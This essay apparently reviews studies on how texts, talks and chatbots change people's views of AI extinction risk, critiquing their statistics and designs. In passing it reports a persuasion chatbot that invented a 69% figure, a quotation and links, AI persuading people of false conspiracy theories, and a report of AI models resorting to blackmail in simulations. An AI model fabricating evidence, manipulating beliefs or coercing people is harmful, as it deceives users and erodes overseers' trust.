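One in five participants were Wilson's friends and family, who by his own account had already heard months of talk about AI risk. Wilson recruited them to check that the surveys worked and then kept their answers in the results. The other 80 came from Prolific.

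Comparing the texts with one another avoids some of these problems, because all four groups answered the same slanted question. The story scored highest, at 1.88, followed by the experts' views (1.52), the eight-year-old (1.36) and literal goals (1.24). These differences were not statistically significant in Wilson's F-test (F = 1.67, p = .179). If the texts were equally effective, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

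Some texts may still work better than others, because each had only 25 readers. Wilson's figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.08 points, so two texts would have to differ by about 0.6 points to reach significance. For the study to have an 80% chance of finding a difference, the true difference would have to be nearly 0.9 points, most of the distance between "slightly" and "moderately" more concerned. Readers of the story scored 0.64 points higher than readers of the literal-goals text, but this was the largest of six possible differences, and none was significant after Wilson corrected for multiple comparisons. A study would need about 390 readers per text to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which would still matter to a campaign choosing between two texts.

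Wilson also reported an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 and took it as evidence of a moderate impact on concern. But f measures how far apart the four texts' averages are, relative to the spread of answers within each group. If every text had raised concern by the same large amount, the true f would be zero. With groups of 25, chance alone would typically produce an f of around 0.17. The study contains no effect size for reading a text compared with reading nothing.

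Wilson described the study as a pilot and hoped to raise money for a larger study. He later told a commenter on his post that he had no current plans for the larger study and was running workshops for the public instead.

### A chatbot that argues for extinction risk

An article gives every reader the same argument, whatever their objection. In October 2025, Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* presented a chatbot that responds to each person's own reasons for doubting that AI could kill everyone. When Samin talked with people such as Uber drivers and parliamentary staff, he found he could tell from their questions what information they were missing. The chatbot was an attempt to automate these conversations.

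After a reply, users can rate how helpful it was from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, the nonprofit behind the chatbot, says on its website that users on average moved "nearly halfway toward having their minds completely changed".

The ratings can't support this. The question is about helpfulness, and only the top label mentions a change of mind, so someone who found the answer clear but disagreed with all of it could still give a 5. One person gave a 0 because they were already convinced. Nobody stated a view before the conversation. People could also leave without rating anything, and Samin acknowledged that those who do rate a reply may be unrepresentative. The Fund also reports that up to 11% of people in some audiences click on its advertisements, but clicks show only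 curiosity.

A commenter called titotal tested the chatbot and accused Samin of building a "lying propaganda bot". The chatbot had cited a paper for a 69% figure that was not in the paper, invented a quotation, and provided only dead links. Samin replied that the page warns users about invented links, and that the chatbot doesn't make up facts to favour its own side. He said that in the same conversation it had stated that surveys do not show an overwhelming majority of researchers giving extinction even a moderate probability. He added that most users discuss the arguments and rarely ask for statistics.

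Samin's reply addresses the accusation of intent, but it does not help a user who believed the 69% figure. A warning at the bottom of a page is weak protection when the invented quotation looks like any other quotation. We can't tell from one person's test how often this happens.

Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether the method depended on being right, or whether someone could use it to persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that it did depend on being right, but he was worried enough about misuse to keep the chatbot's instructions private. The experimental evidence mostly supports Turner's worry. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The great majority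 of the theories were false. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

The researchers then told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but now raised it by only 4.6. A chatbot that sticks to the truth is more persuasive when it argues for a true position, so Samin's answer would be partly correct for a version of his chatbot that never invented evidence.

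### Which part of a conversation persuades

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why such conversations work by removing one element at a time. Each of their 1,290 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system, and then rated their confidence again. In the standard version, the AI argued against the theory with evidence, and belief fell by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, it used analogies, stories and appeals to emotion, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

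No other change made a detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, by 11.6 when the AI was told only to inform them, and by 13.8 when its answers were about half as long. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so some of these changes may have a small effect.

A second experiment, with 903 people, included a control group who chatted with the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group and 14.6 points in the group that had the standard conversation. A single message written for the individual participant produced an estimated 79% of the effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). Most of the persuasion therefore doesn't need a conversation, which is encouraging for short written texts, although a news article can't be written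 for one reader.

Facts matter in political persuasion too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether the persuader was a human or an AI. It also reports that limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to human level. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also examined the link between persuasion and the number of claims a chatbot makes.

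This is less certain to apply to AI risk. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave can learn that it hung from a horizontal rod, but no such fact settles whether a future AI system will resist being switched off. The case for extinction risk relies heavily on reasoning and analogy, and the no-evidence condition removed reasoning along with facts, so it cannot show which of the two a text about AI risk needs to be persuasive. The AI also weakened a belief that participants already held firmly, whereas a text on AI risk is usually meant to create worry in people who have hardly thought about the subject.

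The little evidence on AI risk itself gives emotion a larger role. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's study of 1,200 Americans, found that fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how risky people judged AI to be. In Wilson's pilot, the story ranked first and the most technical explanation last, though that order may be due to chance. But the conspiracy experiments suggest that answering a sceptic's actual objection with specific evidence probably works better than warmth or anecdotes. Samin's chatbot is designed to do this, but nobody has tested it against a control group.

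### What a missing control group costs

Leaving out a control group is sometimes reasonable. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues omitted a group that had no relevant conversation because earlier experiments with the same procedure had shown that beliefs hardly change in such a group. Researchers studying AI risk have no such evidence. By one commenter's count, half of the people who read an unrelated essay in the 2016 experiment still became more concerned.

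The Observatory's surveys show that ordinary people give higher answers just after seeing short material about AI risk. In the April 2023 round, average concern and stated probability rose after all seven items, which makes it unlikely that such material immediately puts most people off. But the surveys can't show how much of the rise came from the material. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, compared with half a point among Alexander's readers. The difference could mean that the public is easier to persuade, that Alexander's readers already knew the arguments, or that paid participants try harder to give the expected answer.

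Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people, so a control group of 20 more would have cost about $31. They could have read about something unrelated to AI, such as lighthouses, and then answered the same question about whether the reading had made them more concerned about AI. Their average score would have shown how much of the 1.50 came from the way Wilson asked.

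## Which arguments change minds, and what counterarguments do

Wilson's pilot had too few readers to show which of his four texts worked best. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and the writer Nathan Young compared ten arguments on a larger sample. They also distinguished how compelling people found an argument from how much it changed their estimate of the danger.

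The arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list Grace and Young published in August 2024. Each argument has a few short premises followed by counterarguments. Grace and Young thought some of the arguments were weak and wondered whether the public would agree. Grace published the results on 4 September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, and warned that the poll was "small and scrappy", without careful analysis or error checking.

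### Ten arguments and a sham

About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They came from Positly, a website that recruits survey participants. Each person first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, reported whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

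Grace and Young also wrote an eleventh text as a control. They presented it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. This is a stricter comparison than an unrelated essay about lighthouses, because readers of the sham argument expect to hear about a danger, as readers of the real arguments do, and can guess just as easily that the researchers might like a higher number.

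The table ranks all eleven texts by how much they raised stated probability, with 1 as the largest increase. Some texts share a range of ranks.

| Text | Argument | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic. | 1–3 |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands. | 1–3 |
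| Loss of control via speed | AI may make events move so fast that people have no time for real choices. | 1–3 |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals by thinking and coordinating better, so a more able AI will dominate humans. | 4–6 |
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals of their own, without knowing how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. | 4–6 |
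| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will become so much better at decisions that people hand most of them over and lose control of the future. | 4–6 |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand the inner workings of AI systems, so a powerful one could have catastrophic side effects. | 7, 8 or 10 |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can lead to results that nobody wants. | 7, 8 or 10 |
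| Large impacts | AI will change society enormously, and enormous changes make large risks more likely. | 7, 8 or 10 |
| Music (sham) | AI might contribute substantially to music production. | 9 |
| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge often see a real chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, for example 5%. | 11 |

### Most people did not move

In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average stated probability was 24% and the median was 11%. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 points. This could happen, for example, if the people who moved up rose by 14 points on average and those who moved down fell by 10 (0.20 × 14 − 0.15 × 10 = 1.3). The Existential Risk Observatory's first set of news items raised stated probability by about seven points, but those items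 were longer and mostly came from well-known outlets.

A sign test can check whether more people moved up than chance would explain. It ignores everyone who gave the same answer twice and treats each remaining person as a coin toss. Of the 500 participants, about 100 moved up and about 75 moved down. A fair coin tossed 175 times would give a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). Because Grace rounded the percentages, the exact p-value could be from about 0.03 to 0.13. This is weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates at all.

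The average rise is no more certain. Grace gave no margin of error. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be about 1.4 points either way, slightly more than the rise itself. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything.

A rise in percentage points means different things at different starting points. For this reason, a reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, suggested measuring how much an argument changes the odds. An argument that doubles the odds raises a 50% estimate to 67%, but a 1% estimate to only about 2%, so an average change in points mostly reflects people whose estimates were already substantial. Going from 24% to 25.3% increases the odds by about 7%.

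The question was also vague. One reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* didn't know what "substantially disempowered" meant, and could imagine versions of it that weren't particularly bad. Another pointed out that many people may be unworried because they expect AI progress to stall. The poll couldn't detect this, because it asked what would happen if humanity developed very advanced AI. Someone who expects such AI in 300 years, or never, could answer 50% and still not be worried.

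### Buttons, sliders and text boxes

Participants gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace attributes this to the difficulty of selecting the same number again without remembering it. Such accidental changes should go up about as often as down, so they barely bias the average, but they inflate the number of people who seem to have changed their minds.

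People who answered by clicking a button for a range changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. This surprised Grace, because a small change of mind usually leaves a person within the same range. When someone does cross a boundary, the recorded change can be much bigger than the real one. Grace treated each range as roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the product of its two ends), so a move from the 1–5% button to the 5–25% button counts as a rise of nine points, from 2.2% to 11.2%, even if the person's estimate only went from 4.9% to 5.1%.

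People also gave much lower answers with the buttons before reading any arguments. Young suggested that buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low probabilities seem more acceptable. The public's estimates of extinction risk generally depend this much on how the question is asked. In one survey, college graduates' median estimate was hundreds of thousands of times lower when they filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events than when they gave a percentage. If the answer format changes estimates more than the arguments do, people probably don't have a settled number in mind for an argument to change. One of Grace's readers, who knew the psychology of reasoning, thought a scale from 0 to 10 might give different results because many people are confused about probabilities.

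### A compelling argument about music

The sham argument ranked third of the eleven arguments for compellingness, ahead of eight that were actually about danger. All eleven averaged between 2 and 3 on the five-point scale. Grace called this a blow to the idea that the public can recognise real arguments as more compelling than random noise.

A less gloomy explanation is that participants answered a different question. Another reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* noted that the music text makes a good case that AI will contribute to music production, and would have rated it highly for that. Some participants may also have regarded machine-made music as a threat. The ranking is unreliable in any case. With about 45 readers per text and a standard deviation of 1.2, two texts would have to differ by about half a point to be statistically distinguishable, and all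 the texts scored within one point of each other.

Individual answers were confusing too. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, explaining that most people expect AI to be good for future technology. Grace found that ratings and changes in estimates were related across the arguments, but not closely.

Even if people who rate an argument higher also tend to change their minds much more, a campaigner couldn't infer from that which argument to use. Suppose argument A has an average rating of 3.0 and raises estimates by 1 point, while argument B has an average rating of 2.5 and raises them by 3 points. Among the readers of each argument, those who gave it higher ratings may still have raised their estimates more. A campaigner who looked only at that pattern would conclude that ratings predict persuasion and choose A, the less persuasive argument.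 A campaign that asks a focus group which message is most convincing could make the same mistake.

### Misuse and speed ahead of hostile AI

The three arguments that raised stated probability most were about what Grace called normal human processes getting out of hand: people gaining too much power, dangerous inventions spreading, and events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new and more capable kind of agent came next. One reader thought the argument about human misuse was the most likely to convince individuals, and Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about misuse than about human survival.

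The poll itself adds little to that evidence. If all eleven texts had worked equally well, about nine of each text's 45 readers would have moved up and seven down. By chance, the best text would then typically have about eight more readers move up than down, and the worst about four more move down than up. Even a ranking produced by chance has a top three, and people can usually find something those three texts have in common.

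The bottom of the ranking is a little more informative, because Grace and Young had their own opinion of which arguments were weakest. They named black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the sham, and all four finished in the bottom five. A random ranking would put all four there about 1.5% of the time. The sham was an easy pick, though, and the chance for the three real arguments alone is 6%. Grace doesn't mention in the post that they wrote down any predictions before seeing the results.

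Messages usually differ only slightly in how persuasive they are. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of choices such as whether to tell a story or mention the opposing side. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. They also found that the version that is better on average can easily be the worse one in a new setting. They studied the form of messages, not their content, so two different arguments might differ more. But the four long essays that Alexander tested in 2016 also had similar results.

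### Why expert opinion came last

Grace was surprised that expert opinion did worst, since people who worry about AI cite it constantly in public. But according to a commenter on the AI Impacts blog, the text described experts' "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" in human extinction. The typical participant had just answered 11%, and the average was 24%. If participants moved halfway towards the experts' 5%, someone at 24% would fall to 14.5%, while someone at 2% would rise only to 3.5%. Since most people started above 5%, the average would fall.

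If this is right, expert opinion came last because participants believed the experts. The same commenter doubted that the starting answers were sincere, arguing that the world would look quite different if the median person really saw a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If so, participants exaggerated at first, and the experts' 5% gave them a more sensible number to use. Under either explanation, people who started below 5% should have raised their estimates, and people who answered with buttons should have lowered theirs less because they started lower. Grace put the data online, so anyone could check both predictions.

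Another reader suggested citing people with more extreme views, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and using the sceptic Yann LeCun as a negative control. If people respond to the number itself, a text that quotes a 50% risk should raise most people's estimates. The poll provides little evidence about expert warnings that contain no number, which other researchers have tested directly.

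Readers on LessWrong also voted expert opinion the least compelling of the ten arguments, but for different reasons. One recalled that AI experts had mostly dismissed the prospect of human-level AI, and that rewording a survey question could shift their forecasts by 20 years. Another argued that experts' opinions don't make AI dangerous, and that people should look at whatever persuaded the experts. A third thought appeals to experts only suited people who don't know the subject well. Most of the public doesn't know it well, so the vote is a poor guide to what would persuade them.

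### What the counterarguments did

In the first round, participants saw each argument as it appeared on the website, with its counterarguments underneath. The results puzzled Grace and Young because people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 moved down, 7 moved up and 12 didn't move. If moves up and down were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the 28 who moved would occur only about 1.3% of the time (sign test). Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall.

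Among people who changed their answer, 75% moved down when they saw counterarguments, compared with 43% in the main round. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap (p ≈ 0.002), but participants weren't randomly assigned to see counterarguments, so we can't conclude that counterarguments reverse the effect of an argument. The rounds took place at different times, so they may have drawn different people, and those people may have just read different news. Other parts of the questionnaire may also have changed between rounds.

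With counterarguments, 70% of participants changed their answer in one direction or the other, compared with 35% in the main round. Longer texts may give people more to react to. But people also change their answers more often when they use sliders, so the gap could be partly due to a different mix of answer formats. Also, Grace and Young investigated counterarguments because the first result was so odd, and odd results from small samples tend to shrink when researchers repeat them.

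The gap is also very large by the standards of persuasion research. If a rise counts as +1, a fall as −1 and no change as 0, the average was −0.35 with counterarguments and +0.05 in the main round. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, three times the typical effect in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. Counterarguments probably do lower people's estimates, but by less than this. A proper test would randomly choose which participants in a single round see counterarguments. It would need about 400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

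The counterarguments that Grace and Young used were brief. For example, they answered the second-species argument by pointing out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. They answered the large-impacts argument by noting that small changes often have large effects too, so by the same reasoning perhaps nobody should leave the house. One LessWrong reader called the counterarguments "consistently bad" and offered a better one against the claim that people won't be able to give AI suitable goals, which was that language models learn from human writing and already have a sophisticated understanding of human motives. If weak objections were enough to lower estimates, stronger ones might lower them further. Or people may have responded more to the existence of objections than to their quality.

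A commenter on the AI Impacts blog found it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments were so powerful, and suggested following each one with a reply. The reply might just shift opinion back, since people may agree with whatever they read last, but the commenter hoped it would cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection and leave readers with a better understanding of the argument. Research on other topics supports the suggestion. Messages that raise objections and answer them tend to persuade better than one-sided messages, while messages that leave objections unanswered, as the website's did, tend to persuade worse.

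A person who vaguely assumed that AI had a 24% chance of ending humanity might reasonably lower that estimate after reading the actual case and objections that point out its gaps. Grace and Young's website is meant to inform people, so a lower estimate can be as good a result as a higher one.

### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

Arguments about AI risk often describe AI systems as if they were people, with wants, thoughts and plans. Critics say this language misleads readers about what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim by changing a text's wording but not its content.

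They took neutral articles about two technologies, large language models and the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites like YouTube, and made two versions of each. The human-like version used verbs such as "think" and presented the AI as acting by itself. The plain version used verbs such as "process" and presented the AI as a tool. In one sentence, for example, what nobody fully understands is how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained unedited excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI, including a newspaper feature on Hinton's warnings and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

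Each packet was seven to eight pages long. Hou and colleagues recruited 900 Americans without a computer science background, assigned them to packets at random and kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

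The human-like wording made almost no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is an effect with how likely they are if there is none. A factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. On loss of control, the data were about seven times more likely if wording had no effect, and the two versions differed by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. A small effect is still possible, especially for people who see such language every day for years.

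This result fits the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which only removing the evidence clearly made the AI less persuasive. However, Hou and colleagues varied the wording only in neutral explainers, not in the Doomsday packet, so their experiment can't show whether a warning becomes more frightening when it says the AI "wants" to survive.

### What the Doomsday packet changed

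Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. They compared its 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. Because chance decided who read which packet, readers of the neutral packets can also serve as a control group. The table shows average changes in points on five-point scales:

| Opinion | Four neutral packets | Doomsday packet | Difference |
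|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing works | +0.19 | −0.32 | −0.51 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.54 | −0.14 | +0.40 |

The before-and-after comparison understated the warning's effect on views of society, although such comparisons usually overstate how persuasive a text is. It showed a change of 0.40 points, but the neutral articles made people slightly more positive about AI, so the warning's effect was half a point.

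Agreement with statements about loss of control fell even among people who had just read about catastrophe, probably because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition. The earlier statements were mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off, which fewer people would accept. The before-and-after comparison was inconclusive, but the comparison between groups is sound because all groups answered the same questions. It suggests that the Doomsday packet raised agreement by about 0.4 points.

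The size of that effect depends on which neutral text the comparison group read. Doomsday readers were 0.58 points higher than people who read about recommendation systems, but only 0.21 points higher than people who read about language models. Those who read the language-model articles had read that nobody fully understands how these systems work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands.

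## Whether newcomers are easier to move than experts

In the 2016 experiment, concern rose most among the readers who knew least about AI risk. Later studies mostly fit this pattern, but they count different groups as experts: people who know the arguments for AI risk well, people who build AI systems but have read little about the risks, and skilled forecasters. All three groups have been hard to persuade, though not necessarily for the same reason.

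### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want.

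*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. The main question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

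Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. After the event, the survey also asked how much they had heard or read about the arguments before that day:

| Prior familiarity | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
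| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out the only person who had heard nothing at all, who must have moved up for the totals to add up.

The more people already knew, the less their estimates rose (a correlation of −0.38, p < 0.001). But the average rise was almost the same for people with moderate familiarity as for near-newcomers. Fewer of the moderately familiar raised their estimates, but those who did raised them further. The figures imply a rise of at least 27 points for each of them, compared with about 20 for each near-newcomer whose estimate rose.

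Ten experts are too few to show that experts respond differently from others who know the subject well. If each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as people with a great deal of familiarity, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Only two experts moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they call the result tentative.

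### What else could explain the Harvard result

This audience was unusual. People had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already in the 40–60% range. The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, although respondents to that survey were not told to assume unimpeded development. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The near-newcomers started out about as worried as everyone else in the room, so they were not typical of people who know little about the arguments.

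Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the main analysis. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they found Soares unconvincing. But those forty would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each to cancel out the average rise. That seems unlikely, since only 6 of the 89 people who answered both surveys lowered theirs.

Grouping answers into 20-point ranges exaggerates some changes. A person who goes from 59% to 61% enters the next range, so the analysis counts a rise of 20 points. The paper's headline figure, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, has the same problem because the median can only move from one range's midpoint to another's. The 6-point rise in the average is a better measure of how much people's answers changed.

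Asking about familiarity only at the end is a more serious weakness, because the hour-long talk could have influenced the answer. People whose estimates had just jumped might conclude that they hadn't known much before, while those who hadn't changed their minds might feel that they already knew the arguments. If enough people reasoned like this, the less familiar groups would show larger rises even if prior knowledge made no difference. Asking at the start would have avoided this.

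There was also no control group, and the speaker trying to persuade the audience co-wrote the study. Answering anonymously on a phone probably reduced the pressure to please him but did not remove it. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 28 points, a demand effect as large as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's average bound would be about 3.6 points, more than half of the rise. Newcomers might also be more prone to such effects because their views are less settled.

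People's average confidence in their own answers rose along with their estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and near-newcomers' confidence rose by 0.80. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really changed their minds. But someone who wanted to give the expected answers could raise both numbers. Near-newcomers had also spent most of the hour listening to one side's leading advocate, so their new confidence doesn't mean their estimates had become more accurate.

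Still, the result agrees with the 2016 result, which came from a different audience and used written essays. None of the near-newcomers at Harvard moved down, which would be surprising if they were unsure and answering at random. Newcomers who are willing to listen are probably easier to move than experts. Neither study covers newcomers who would never attend such a talk or finish such an essay.

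### What machine-learning researchers like to read

People who build AI systems are few but especially important to campaigners, because they could work on making the systems safer. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study to find out which introductions to AI safety these people prefer. About 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences read or watched eight items and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

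Jacob Steinhardt's blog series "More Is Different for AI" ranked first on all three questions. Gates's own talk about interviews with AI researchers and Sam Bowman's essay for researchers who work on language ranked next overall, followed by texts by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why deep learning might make AI hard to align with human goals did worse, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI did worst. Gates and Burns admired the last two, as did many people they knew who already worried about AI.

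The researchers disliked philosophical approaches and texts that dwelt on existential risk or fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. Steinhardt's distinction between two ways of thinking about AI safety helps explain these preferences. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out.

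But the pilot did not measure whether anyone became more concerned. Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that existential risk is real, while the part of Steinhardt's series that participants read barely mentions it, so a researcher who thinks the risk is nonsense can still agree with Steinhardt. The sham argument about music in Grace and Young's poll was also easy for skeptics to agree with. One reader of the pilot's results guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but would come away from Gates's talk knowing the basic case for catastrophe. If so, the talk would be more persuasive than the posts, even though participants ranked it second to them.

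Other features of the design make small differences in the ranking unreliable. Each participant went through all eight items in a set order, so an early item could affect how they judged a later one. Participants also knew who had written each text. Another reader suspected that researchers call an argument deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. He or she suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but had no money or time to test it.

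### Experts who had not met the arguments

Machine-learning researchers can be experts on AI and still be newcomers to the arguments about its risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

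| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
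| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well and at least 37% knew a little about it. Even so, most of them did not know this idea, which is a central step in the argument that an AI would resist being switched off.

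Experts who knew the ideas better were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field also found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated and tended to want advanced AI sooner. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and that people might not be able to control. The first group knew less about AI safety, so Field suggests some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

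Knowing about AI safety concepts may make people more worried, but the correlations are weak evidence that it does. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. The worry could also come first, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And the safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI risk, knew the terms and were very worried. A few such people can produce a correlation in a sample of this size even if knowledge makes no difference to anyone else.

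Concern also involved more than one attitude. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A campaigner therefore can't assume that an expert who dismisses talk of catastrophe thinks nobody should work on preventing one.

Field then tested whether reading would change experts' views. Software randomly assigned each participant an excerpt that took less than five minutes to read:

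- Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, explaining why AI might end up with the wrong goals.
- Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies, which concentrates on technologies other than AI.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very powerful AI arriving soon.
- An article from the magazine *Wired* on preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk and served as the control.

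Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern seemed to increase slightly, but the changes were not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some of their criticisms were similar to those in the Gates and Burns pilot. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts that extend a trend line far into the future.

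The survey can't show that experts are harder to move than anyone else, although Field sees the small changes as a sign that the experts held robust worldviews. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Given a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the five-point scale, and the precision that a pre-test usually adds, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the true difference was about 0.6 points or more. This is half a standard deviation, more than twice the typical effect in persuasion research. The essays in the 2016 experiment probably had a smaller effect than that, even though their readers had more time with them.

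### Eight weeks of argument

Having experts read a five-minute excerpt doesn't test whether they would change their minds after considering the other side's arguments at length. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict the future, has tested this twice. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either group's views. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

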